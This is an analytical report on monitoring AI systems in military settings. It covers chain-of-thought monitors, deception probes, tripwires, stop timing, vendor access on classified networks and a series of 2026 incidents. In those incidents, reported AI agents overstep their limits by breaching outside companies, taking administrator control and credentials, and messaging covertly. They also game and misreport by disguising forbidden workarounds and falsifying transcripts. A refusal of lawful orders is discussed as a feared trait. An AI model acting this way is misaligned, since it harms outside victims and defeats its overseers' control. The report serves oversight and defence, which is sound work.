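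People disagree about how much further monitorability will fall. Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes data through the same layers several times and so lets the model do more work before it writes each word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The study of looped models gives some support to both sides, since monitorability fell on some tasks as the number of loops rose but stayed fairly stable on others. The models in the study are tiny by current standards, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

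Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, quoted by The Stack, said that reasoning monitoring "has no good substitute now" in the company's strategy against misalignment. OpenAI also describes the model's underlying alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. A headquarters that used reasoning monitors in place of evidence about dispositions would rely on the monitors more than OpenAI does.

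In the house example, whether a monitor catches the omission depends on what the model writes in its reasoning. "The observer's comment will delay approval, so leave it out" would alert any competent monitor. "Unconfirmed, omit for brevity" is harder to assess, because it could be an excuse or an honest but poor judgement. OpenAI saw something similar in coding tests, where Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code tidying, while Sol more openly called it a way past the restriction. If the model writes nothing about the observer, the monitor has no evidence of intent and can only compare the summary with its sources.

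### Probes of internal activity

A probe looks for signs of deception that the model may not have written down. As a language model processes each word, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers collect activations from examples that they have labelled deceptive or honest, and then train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The usual choice is logistic regression. If *h* is the list of activations at one word, the probe calculates

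score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

where *w* gives a weight to each activation and *b* is a constant. Training picks the values of *w* and *b* that bring deceptive examples close to 1 and honest ones close to 0. The staff then chooses a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. Once trained, a probe needs very little computing power, because the activations already exist and the rest is a multiplication and a sum.

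*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares this basic design with more elaborate ones. In one, researchers ask the model "Was your last response deceptive?", fill in "No" as its answer, and apply the probe to the resulting activations.

Zhang and colleagues trained separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation, and used the highest score at any word as the score for the whole run. On the scale used for the kidney model, the probes scored 0.979, which means that a randomly chosen deceptive run would outscore a randomly chosen honest one about 98 times in 100. But when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2 per cent of honest runs, the probes detected 56.8 per cent of deceptive runs. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, they detected only 18.9 per cent. A few honest runs with very high scores can cause this, because the threshold has to be set above most of them. At the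 stricter setting, a cell that produced 200 honest summaries a day would get about two false alarms, and the probes would miss about four out of five deceptive summaries.

Zhang and colleagues describe their experiment as preliminary. They had few real examples of concealment and equivocation, so they used Gemini 3.8 Flash to write synthetic ones. It is unclear whether a probe trained partly on synthetic conversations about everyday tasks would work on targeting files.

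Other work suggests that a probe's performance depends heavily on the choice of training examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that their best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the score on that scale by just 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. The pair of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. Earlier probes also flagged responses that were not deceptive. A probe can pick up something that merely accompanies deception in its training data, such as a formal tone. *Caught in the Act* includes two checks for this problem.

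Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception concern them and train probes for those. A targeting cell could give a model old files, instruct it to leave out doubts about civilians, and use the resulting activations as examples of deception. But a model that conceals something on instruction may differ internally from one that does so unprompted. The cell would still need to test the probe on cases of unprompted concealment, and it might have none.

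A concealment probe might produce a high score around the words "nobody has confirmed civilians" if the model suppressed the observer's doubt. But if the model overlooked the washing on the roof, even a perfect deception probe would detect nothing, and the officer would approve the strike with the same gap in the summary.

### Access and combinations

The first three types of monitor need only data that the customer's own systems can record. A monitor of written reasoning needs the raw reasoning. An ordinary probe needs either the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or a vendor willing to run the probe and share the scores. A military customer that rents a commercial model may have neither the raw reasoning nor what it needs to use a probe.

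Vendors often supply summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. AISI found that up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks when it used Astra through the ordinary customer interface. It warned that this could undermine monitoring if it also happened in real use. Specialist evaluators can also lack access to a model's reasoning. Apollo Research compared Astra with GPT-5.5 rather than Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

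Zhang and colleagues' method is a partial way around the lack of weights. They replayed transcripts from all the models they tested through GLM-4.7-Flash, whose weights are public, and applied their probes to that model's activations. A headquarters could do the same with the records of a commercial assistant. But the activations would reflect how GLM-4.7-Flash represents the transcript, so the probes could not detect anything the original model represented internally but never wrote down, and detecting that is much of the reason for using a probe.

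Combining monitors helps if they miss different failures. Two monitors that each detect 80 per cent of failures would together detect 96 per cent if their misses were independent, but they would also raise nearly twice as many false alarms. Their misses are unlikely to be independent if they have similar inputs. A rule applied to the log and a judge given only the summary would both miss the observer's doubt, and adding more judges without the sources would not help. A better pair would be a judge that compares each summary with its sources and a monitor of the model's reasoning. The cell could run this judge without the vendor's help, and the judge is also the monitor most likely to find the missing doubt before the officer decides.

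## Tripwires: automatic stops and the time available to act

If a monitor detects that the summary of the house left out the doubt, the alarm helps only if someone halts the strike before the officer's ten minutes run out. A tripwire makes the response automatic, so it doesn't have to wait for a person.

A tripwire has four parts. For the planning assistant, they could be:

- measured condition: whether the officer whose authority a request uses is logged in
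- threshold: one request under the authority of an officer who is not
- automatic response: the gateway holds the request and withdraws the assistant's permission to file others
- fallback: a duty planner files requests by hand until someone has investigated

This tripwire would have stopped the overstep during the fuel shortage even if the staff knew nothing about the assistant's dispositions. If a dangerous action has to pass through a working gate, the model's inclination to attempt it matters much less. For such actions, tripwires are a better substitute for test evidence than the other three methods. The Pentagon's testing manual already calls for automated disengage functions and a way to return to an earlier version.

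A tripwire can also be triggered by a count, such as ten emergency waivers in a week, or by the score from a behavioural monitor. A tripwire that relies on the monitor's score misses whatever the monitor misses.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers have used a similar idea, called runtime assurance, for decades. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. A complex controller flies the aircraft because it performs better, and a simple controller, which engineers can check thoroughly, serves as the backup. A small piece of switching logic monitors the aircraft and switches control between the two.

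The switch has to happen before the aircraft reaches the limit, while the simple controller can still keep it safe. Let *S* be the set of safe states, and *R* the smaller set of states from which the simple controller can keep the aircraft inside *S*. The complex controller stays in command only while every state the aircraft could reach before the next check lies in *R*. The rule doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can apply it to a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

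Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. The switching logic checks its position every half second, the simple controller needs another half second to take over, and the drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It may travel 20 metres before braking begins and 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking, so the threshold for handover has to be at least 70 metres inside the edge. If a tailwind weakens the braking and the engineers haven't allowed for it, the drone could cross the edge even though every component worked as designed.

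The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began using on the F-16 in 2014, applies the same principle to a human pilot. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to get too close to the ground to recover, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then gives control back. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his F-16 out of the dive. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

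That is a strong record, but calculating a detection rate would also require a count of the crashes that the system should have prevented and didn't. The designers' priorities may be more useful to a headquarters. The first was to do no harm, the second to stay out of the pilot's way, and the third to prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already. Needless recoveries are rare, and each interrupts the flight for a few seconds.

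The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends runtime assurance for military autonomy, using a "wrapper" around the system with authority to intervene and bring it to a fail-safe condition. The wrapper is deterministic, so it always responds to the same input in the same way. The guidebook presents runtime assurance mainly as an aid to testing, since testers can try riskier manoeuvres when the wrapper will recover the vehicle. It also says that the wrapper itself needs verification. The department expects the same monitoring to continue into deployment.

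The guidebook covers systems that act physically. It leaves out business systems and "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it would not cover the planning assistant or the tool that summarised the file on the house.

### Actions and advice

Runtime assurance transfers well to an AI system when software can measure the relevant state, someone can write down the limit beforehand, and the check can run before the action takes effect. Geofences meet these conditions. The loitering munition in Browne and Bailey's example, which looked for targets outside its authorised area, would have triggered a geofence regardless of how well its makers had tested its alignment. Permissions also meet the conditions, because a gateway can compare each request with a list of what the agent may do.

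Tripwires also suit weapons release. A simple interlock can block firing unless the aim point lies inside an approved area, a named officer has entered a code within the last few minutes, and no friendly unit has reported a position nearby. It can't distinguish a command post from a family home at the aim point. A tripwire limits where and when a system can do harm, but within those limits the choice of target still depends on the model and the people using it.

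The specification problem also applies to tripwires for persuasion, omission and biased advice. The Department of Defense calls defining the safety boundary a significant challenge even for vehicles, where the variables are things like speed and position. With the planning tool that stopped listing withdrawal as an option, the staff could block any list that lacks it, but the model could satisfy the rule by including a withdrawal plan so poor that nobody would choose it.

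Timing is also harder with advice. A gateway can hold a transport request, but a slanted summary can influence an officer as soon as the officer reads it, so the tripwire would have to act before then. Something would then have to replace the summary, and no simple, trusted program can write an honest one. The nearest substitute is to show the officer the three original reports, but reading them may take more than the ten minutes available.

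Language-model agents may also violate an assumption behind Simplex. The architecture allows for a complex controller that is faulty, as an autopilot might be, but not for one that looks for ways around the switching logic. During the July incident at OpenAI described below, agents obtained credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the systems meant to control them, and to use several independent controls for each purpose. A headquarters should therefore run its gateway on a system that the agent can't reach, and make sure that the gateway covers every route. If the planning assistant can't file a request but can email the depot, a clerk there may act on the email and load the trucks.

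### The timing condition

A stop prevents harm only if it is complete before the harm occurs:

detection delay + decision time + stopping time < time to harm

The time to harm runs from the start of the failure. Decision time is how long someone takes to decide to stop the system, and stopping time is how long the system takes to stop once told to. An automatic response cuts decision time to almost nothing but doesn't change the time to harm or the stopping time. The slowest plausible case matters more than the average, because an alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday may take far longer to reach anyone.

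The figures in this table are invented, except for the cyber agent's three minutes, which come from the July incident. Each row assumes that a person makes the decision.

| System and failure | Detection | Decision | Stopping | Total | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics agent files an unapproved fuel request | 60 min | 20 min | 15 min | 95 min | 240 min |
| Cyber agent enters a network outside its orders | 5 min | 30 min | 10 min | 45 min | 3 min |
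| Air-defence system engages a friendly helicopter | 10 s | 15 s | 5 s | 30 s | 25 s |

The logistics agent meets the condition comfortably. The trucks leave four hours after a request is filed. Someone checks the log every hour, a duty officer needs 20 minutes to understand the request, and a call to the depot cancels it. If the depot introduced automatic loading and the trucks left after half an hour, the same monitoring would be too slow. The staff could then hold every request for two hours before releasing it, which would lengthen the time to harm but also delay legitimate requests.

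The cyber agent is supposed to defend a headquarters network, but it finds a password and uses it to enter an ally's network. A duty officer would have far too little time to investigate and decide what to do. In the July incident, three minutes passed between one agent's decisive step and the first exposure of internal data at the company it attacked. An automatic block on any connection outside an approved list could work, since it acts before the agent gets in. The staff can also gain time by setting the tripwire to trigger on an earlier sign of trouble. In July, agents had reached the public internet more than three days before that data was exposed, so an alarm on first outside contact would have left days to respond.

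In the air-defence case, software on a ship labels a friendly helicopter as an incoming missile. Five seconds later it launches an interceptor, which takes another 20 seconds to reach the helicopter. The watch officer notices the mistake, decides and sends an abort command 30 seconds after the labelling, which is five seconds too late even if the interceptor can accept the command. Only a check before launch meets the condition. For example, an interlock could block launches against anything slower than 100 metres per second, which would protect almost every helicopter.

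That interlock would also stop the ship from firing at slow attack drones.

### False stops and safe fallbacks

An alarm is rarely certain, so a staff needs to decide how likely a failure has to be before the system stops. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *M* the cost of missing a real failure and *F* the cost of a false stop. Stopping is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or

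*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A false stop of the planning assistant might leave the staff planning by hand for a night. A missed overstep might send a brigade's fuel to the wrong place, which the staff could judge 40 times worse. If so, they should stop the assistant whenever the chance of a real overstep exceeds 1 in 41, or about 2.4 per cent. Most of those stops would be false, but the expected harm from stopping would still be lower than from letting the assistant continue.

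For the ship, the right threshold for stopping depends on the situation. On a quiet patrol, holding fire does little harm, so an alarm with a 5 per cent chance of being right is probably reason enough to stop. During a missile attack, a false stop could lead to the loss of the ship. If the captain considers that as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A tripwire with one fixed threshold will be wrong in at least one of these situations, while one with a combat setting relies on somebody choosing the right setting under pressure.

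As a result, crews will probably loosen or switch off their tripwires in combat. They may be right to do so, but combat also brings deadlines like those that made GPT-5.2 more aggressive in Payne's games. A commander who fielded a system because it had tripwires could therefore lose much of that protection when evidence about the system's dispositions was also weakest.

The ground collision system avoids most of this problem because a safe fallback nearly always exists. An aircraft climbing with its wings level is in little danger from the terrain for the next few seconds. The planning assistant also has a fallback if the headquarters still has planners who can do the work by hand. After a year of relying on the assistant, the headquarters may have too few of them, or they may be out of practice. Switching the assistant off for a day every month would be a sensible way to see how they manage.

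A cyber agent is harder to stop safely. If it is halfway through changing a network's passwords, an abrupt stop may lock out the people who depend on the network. Ending the process also doesn't undo what the agent has already set up. OpenAI said that in the first hours of 20 July its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. The company reported that the model family was shut down by 23 July, then found and shut down another version on 29 July. Stopping time therefore runs until the last of these effects ends.

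The ship under attack may have no safe state. If the system holds fire, a missile may hit the ship, and if it fires, an interceptor may hit a friendly helicopter. The best fallback is probably a simpler mode with narrower rules, or a neighbouring ship that can cover the gap. Both need their own preparation and tests before the system enters service.

### The incidents of 2026

Five incidents give a rough idea of how quickly organisations notice a failure in practice. None was a military deployment, and at least four happened while companies were testing or training their own models. The details of the Medicare and 20 September cases are less certain than those of the others, and the table marks what is unconfirmed.

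| Incident | Start | Discovery | Delay | Discovered by | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems from misconfigured evaluations | From April | 23–24 July | Three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic, in a review of old records | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems during a test | May | Late July at the latest | Up to three months | Apparently Irregular, the testing firm | 18 September |
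| An AI agent gains access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | One to three months | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 8 July (outside access); 11 July (data exposed) | By 13 July at Hugging Face; 19–20 July at OpenAI | About two days from exposure; about 11 days from outside access | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
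| An incident in an OpenAI training run, which the company then stops | 20 September | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI | Late September |

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented case. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the dates for OpenAI's detection and response come from the company's own account.

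Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the warnings began well before the breach. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity eventually overloaded a shared server, which went down late on 4 July. Responders found only then that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. The responders took it offline, fixed what they had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the public internet again.

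The June alert shows that detection is only part of the timing condition. The alarm went off 11 days before that outside access and two weeks before anyone's data leaked. That was ample time, but the people who received the alert made the wrong decision, apparently because they mistook the activity for part of a test that was meant to involve hacking. A headquarters could easily make the same mistake with a cyber agent, whose normal work also looks like an attack. The quick restart suggests that a tripwire needs a rule for resetting it as well as one for triggering it. For instance, the reset rule could be that nobody restores the system until someone has explained why it misbehaved.

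Hugging Face's internal data was first exposed at 04:38 on 11 July. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 8 July and 19 July, when a tool noticed agents misusing accounts inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI did not connect that alert with Hugging Face until the next day. Counted from the first outside access, the time to harm was about 77 hours and the detection delay was about 276 hours. Even if OpenAI had stopped the agents the moment they were detected, it would have acted more than a week after the data was first exposed.

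Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found it with the help of a language model that sorts security signals from everyday noise. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a secondary account, puts the end of the agents' access at 13 July, about two days after the first exposure. By then, agents had copied private code. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

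The victim therefore detected the breach before the operator did, and the two companies could share what they had found. A military operator can't count on that cooperation. If a cyber agent strayed into an adversary's network, the adversary might notice first and treat the intrusion as a deliberate attack.

Stopping also took time after the alert at 12:03 on 19 July. Agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, and responders didn't begin to stop the runs until 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI has since introduced a stricter rule for its monitors of written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that a serious alert is false. Under a similar rule, staff would have had to order a pause by about 13:03, which would have left an hour and 40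 minutes to carry it out before the agents read the secrets.

The new rule addresses the mistake of 27 June by making a pause the default when staff are unsure. OpenAI also plans to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, which would be a full tripwire. A false stop delays an evaluation, so the rule makes sense for OpenAI. The same rule would be far more dangerous for a system defending a ship.

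OpenAI adds that its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left many hours to act. But the company worked this out after the breach, when it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. A tripwire could also be undermined if agents alter the records it relies on. METR found small falsifications by agents in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, whereas OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs its monitors read. The two may have examined different records. Either way, a tripwire should rely on records that the agent cannot edit.

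Anthropic discovered its incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past evaluation runs. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs. Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the environment had an open internet connection. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to four months, and the company concedes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

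Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published its account, and they hadn't noticed anything either. In the most serious case, the model had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

In another of the incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after roughly an hour, while Anthropic didn't learn of it until the July review. An automatic stop within an hour would be excellent for most logistics failures, but here it was too slow to prevent 15 real systems from downloading and running the package.

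Google's case took the longest to become public. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that the breaches happened in May and that Irregular notified the relevant AI companies in late July. Anthropic contacted Irregular about its own incidents on 27 July, so Anthropic's review may have led to the discovery of Google's breaches. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI laboratories not to have disclosed such a lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Public disclosure came about seven weeks after discovery, so counts of published incidents will tend to understate the number already known.

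The June access to the Medicare portal was discovered in August, one to three months later. The 20 September incident may be the closest to a working stop, since OpenAI halted the training run. But the date alone doesn't show whether the halt took minutes or hours, or what the agent had done by then.

These delays may overstate what a military operator should expect. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off many of the safeguards they use for customers, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that giving a model the instructions and software of its coding product could cut its tendency to compromise outside systems in these tests by more than 99 per cent. But these companies had built the models, employed large security teams and kept detailed records, and most headquarters would have fewer of these advantages.

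In several cases, the model stopped before anyone noticed what it was doing. Google told reporters that Gemini had stopped all three of its breaches once it recognised that the companies were real. An internal Anthropic research model did the same. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system and carried on. No tripwire intervened in any of these cases, so how much damage the models did depended on their dispositions.

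## Monitoring on classified and disconnected networks

Anthropic found its three incidents within about a day because it could search its own records. The vendor of a model on a classified network usually can't search the model's records. The people allowed to open a log there and the people who could interpret it often work for different organisations, on networks that don't connect.

Suppose the planning assistant runs on a secret network and files the fuel request under the other officer's authority. The software logs the time, the assistant's orders, its written reasoning and the request. Headquarters staff can tell from this record that the assistant overstepped. To learn whether it tends to do so, someone would have to compare the session with the model's training and its behaviour for other customers, and usually only the vendor has that information.

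### The path of one log record

The Department of War sorts cloud services into Impact Levels by how sensitive the data are. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. The department's public cloud security guide defines no higher level, but people generally use "Level 7" for top-secret and more tightly restricted work.

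A clearance at the right level isn't always enough to open a record. Some operations keep information in a compartment, which is open only to people on an access list. If the fuel is for such an operation, a network administrator with a top-secret clearance may still not be allowed to open the record.

Because the network is air-gapped, the record can leave only by controlled transfer. An electronic guard may check each file against fixed rules, or an authorised person may review the file and carry it across on a disc. Transfers into a classified network are easier because officials mainly look for malicious software, whereas a reviewer has to confirm that an outgoing file contains nothing classified. That review is quick for a count of alarms but slow for a long session full of unit names, locations and free text. The reviewer could cut the record down to one line stating that the model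 acted without authority, but that would be of little use to a researcher.

The table follows the record outwards from the headquarters. Access varies with the system and the contract, so these are typical answers.

| Who | Can they see the record? | What could they make of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the planner on shift) | Sees the plan, but usually not the log | Might notice a request that nobody approved |
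| Unit (the headquarters staff) | Yes, if they are on the access list | Know the orders, but see only their own sessions |
| Network owner | Accounts, times and volumes; contents only with the right access | Could spot odd use of an account, but don't know the orders |
| Test office | On request, if it has people on the access list | Could compare the session with the trial report |
| Vendor's cleared staff | If the contract provides for them and the unit admits them | Know the model, but can't take the record back to their office |
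| Vendor's safety team | Normally only a declassified summary | Could compare it with training data and other customers, if the summary has enough detail |

Other companies may also stand between the developer and the unit using the model. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes how Claude reached classified environments after Anthropic partnered with the software company Palantir and with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic might therefore need help from an integrator and a cloud provider, as well as the unit's permission, to see a single session.

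### What Anthropic could see and change

The most detailed public evidence on a vendor's access comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the department, which has used a dedicated version of Claude, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the model is in place Anthropic can't read the department's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. Anthropic's limits on use are purely contractual because it has no technical means of enforcing them.

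Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't intervene. The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. It isn't public who in the department reads the Claude Gov scores, or whether anyone does. Because the scores rate what users ask for, a request for a fuel plan would presumably score low even if the model overstepped in carrying it out.

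Anthropic can change the model's behaviour only by training a new model to replace it. The department and its cloud providers test each new model first. They give it realistic prompts and compare its responses with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. A deployed model can't change on its own, so military users wouldn't suddenly find it behaving differently, as ChatGPT's users did in April 2025. But if Anthropic learned of a dangerous tendency from its civilian customers, it couldn't correct the military copy remotely.

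### The agreements of 2026

The lawsuit arose from a disagreement about terms of use. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

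OpenAI reached an agreement for classified use the same day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with safeguards that OpenAI runs and updates. These include classifiers, programs that sort inputs or outputs into categories. OpenAI won't supply models without safety training, or models for edge devices, which are hardware in the field such as a drone's onboard computer. Cleared OpenAI engineers will help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". The department may use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or policy requires human control. Under an update of 2 March, intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

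These terms provide for much of what Claude Gov lacked, including cleared people who know the model. OpenAI says that under this set-up it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the red lines mostly concern what people do with the model, and a classifier for mass surveillance isn't designed to flag a fuel request. The contract also bars using the model for high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval, which is closer to the planning assistant's overstep. OpenAI doesn't explain whether its safeguards check for this, how its researchers would see a session inside a compartment, or what they could tell uncleared colleagues about it.

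Google's terms are known only from press reports. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) summarises a Reuters report of 28 April, itself based on reporting by The Information, that Google had signed a classified agreement permitting "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions. A Google spokesperson described the arrangement as access to commercial models on industry-standard terms, which leaves open whether Google can see any logs.

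On 1 May the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for "lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7. It presented the number of vendors as protection against dependence on any one. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. On 10 September he estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to move by the end of the month.

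Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Those judgements concern performance rather than dispositions. Changing vendors disrupts continuity in dispositions more than an ordinary update does, because a different company trained the new model. A unit that had monitored Claude for a year would have to start its record again.

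### Operational control and retained safeguards

The Pentagon's main argument is that a commander can't depend on a tool that an outside company might withhold. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. In an urgent case, the commander would have to wait for the company to decide. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

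The court in California found on 27 August that the designation was unlawful and that Anthropic did not have the access Michael feared. By then the government had backed away from claiming that it did. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second statute covers risks from "any person", while the first covers only those from an "adversary". The majority concluded that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment.

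In effect, the majority treated a disposition as a security risk. If training inclines a model to refuse some lawful orders, a commander can't remove that inclination during a battle, whether or not the vendor has a switch. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations. The court found this fear reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

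The evidence that Claude Gov had that disposition was thin. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the model that refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was the general commercial one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A count of the lawful tasks that Claude Gov had refused on the department's own networks would have been much better evidence for either side, and routine monitoring of dispositions could provide such a count.

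Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it.

The companies base their case on their knowledge of the models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to the department in January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic thought Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI argues that usage policies are weak protection by themselves and that a vendor should keep control of technical safeguards. The California findings support OpenAI's first point, since Anthropic could not check whether anyone followed its policy.

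Seventeen former national security officials argue in a brief that developers can't keep their safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, vendors may offer the military fewer safeguards, and possibly fewer monitors.

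The two positions are easier to reconcile on monitoring than on terms of use, because a vendor can interpret a model's logs without having the power to stop the model. The department could keep sole control of the model and still let cleared vendor researchers read the sessions that a monitor flags. It would have reason to hesitate, because those researchers would also learn how the military uses the model. One of Michael's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection to it. A contract could limit what vendor staff may do with what they learn, but the department would have to trust them to comply.

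### Baselines, updates and separate networks

Even with good access, a headquarters can't simply adopt the monitoring results of civilian users. OpenAI's rate of one serious flag in about 1,600 tasks came from coding work inside the company. A headquarters gives its model different tasks and instructions, and may use a different model, as Claude Gov's users do. A civilian monitor that flags discussion of explosives would flag much of a targeting cell's ordinary work. Each unit therefore needs a baseline from its own network. The department's preference for several vendors adds to the work, since three models on each of three networks would need nine baselines. But it also allows cross-checks, because one company's model can check another's summaries and may not miss the same problems.

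A model and its monitor may also arrive at different times. Suppose a vendor releases a new model and a matching monitor on 1 March. The model reaches the secret network after 30 days, as the department wants, but the monitor goes through ordinary software approval and takes 120 days. For 90 days, or 4,500 tasks at the planning assistant's pace, the old monitor scores the new model. If the new model writes down much less of its reasoning than its predecessor, as GPT-6 Astra does, the old monitor may flag fewer sessions because it has less to read, and staff could mistake this for better behaviour. The department could hold back each model until its monitor is ready, but this would conflict with the 30-day target.

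Separate networks also divide the evidence. Suppose six networks run the same model, each handles 10,000 tasks a month, the model oversteps once in 10,000 tasks on average, and analysts need three cases to recognise a pattern. If the networks pool their records, analysts have about a 94 per cent chance of seeing three cases within a month. If they do not, the chance that at least one network sees three is about 39 per cent. Pooling also makes clean records more informative. Six networks with 5,000 clean tasks each could together put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but each alone could only put it below about 1 in 1,700.

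The networks could share counts of failures instead of session records, because a number is easier to clear for release. They would all have to classify failures the same way, and a count wouldn't explain why the failures happened. Even so, a secret-level headquarters that learned of three similar oversteps on a top-secret network would know to check its own logs.

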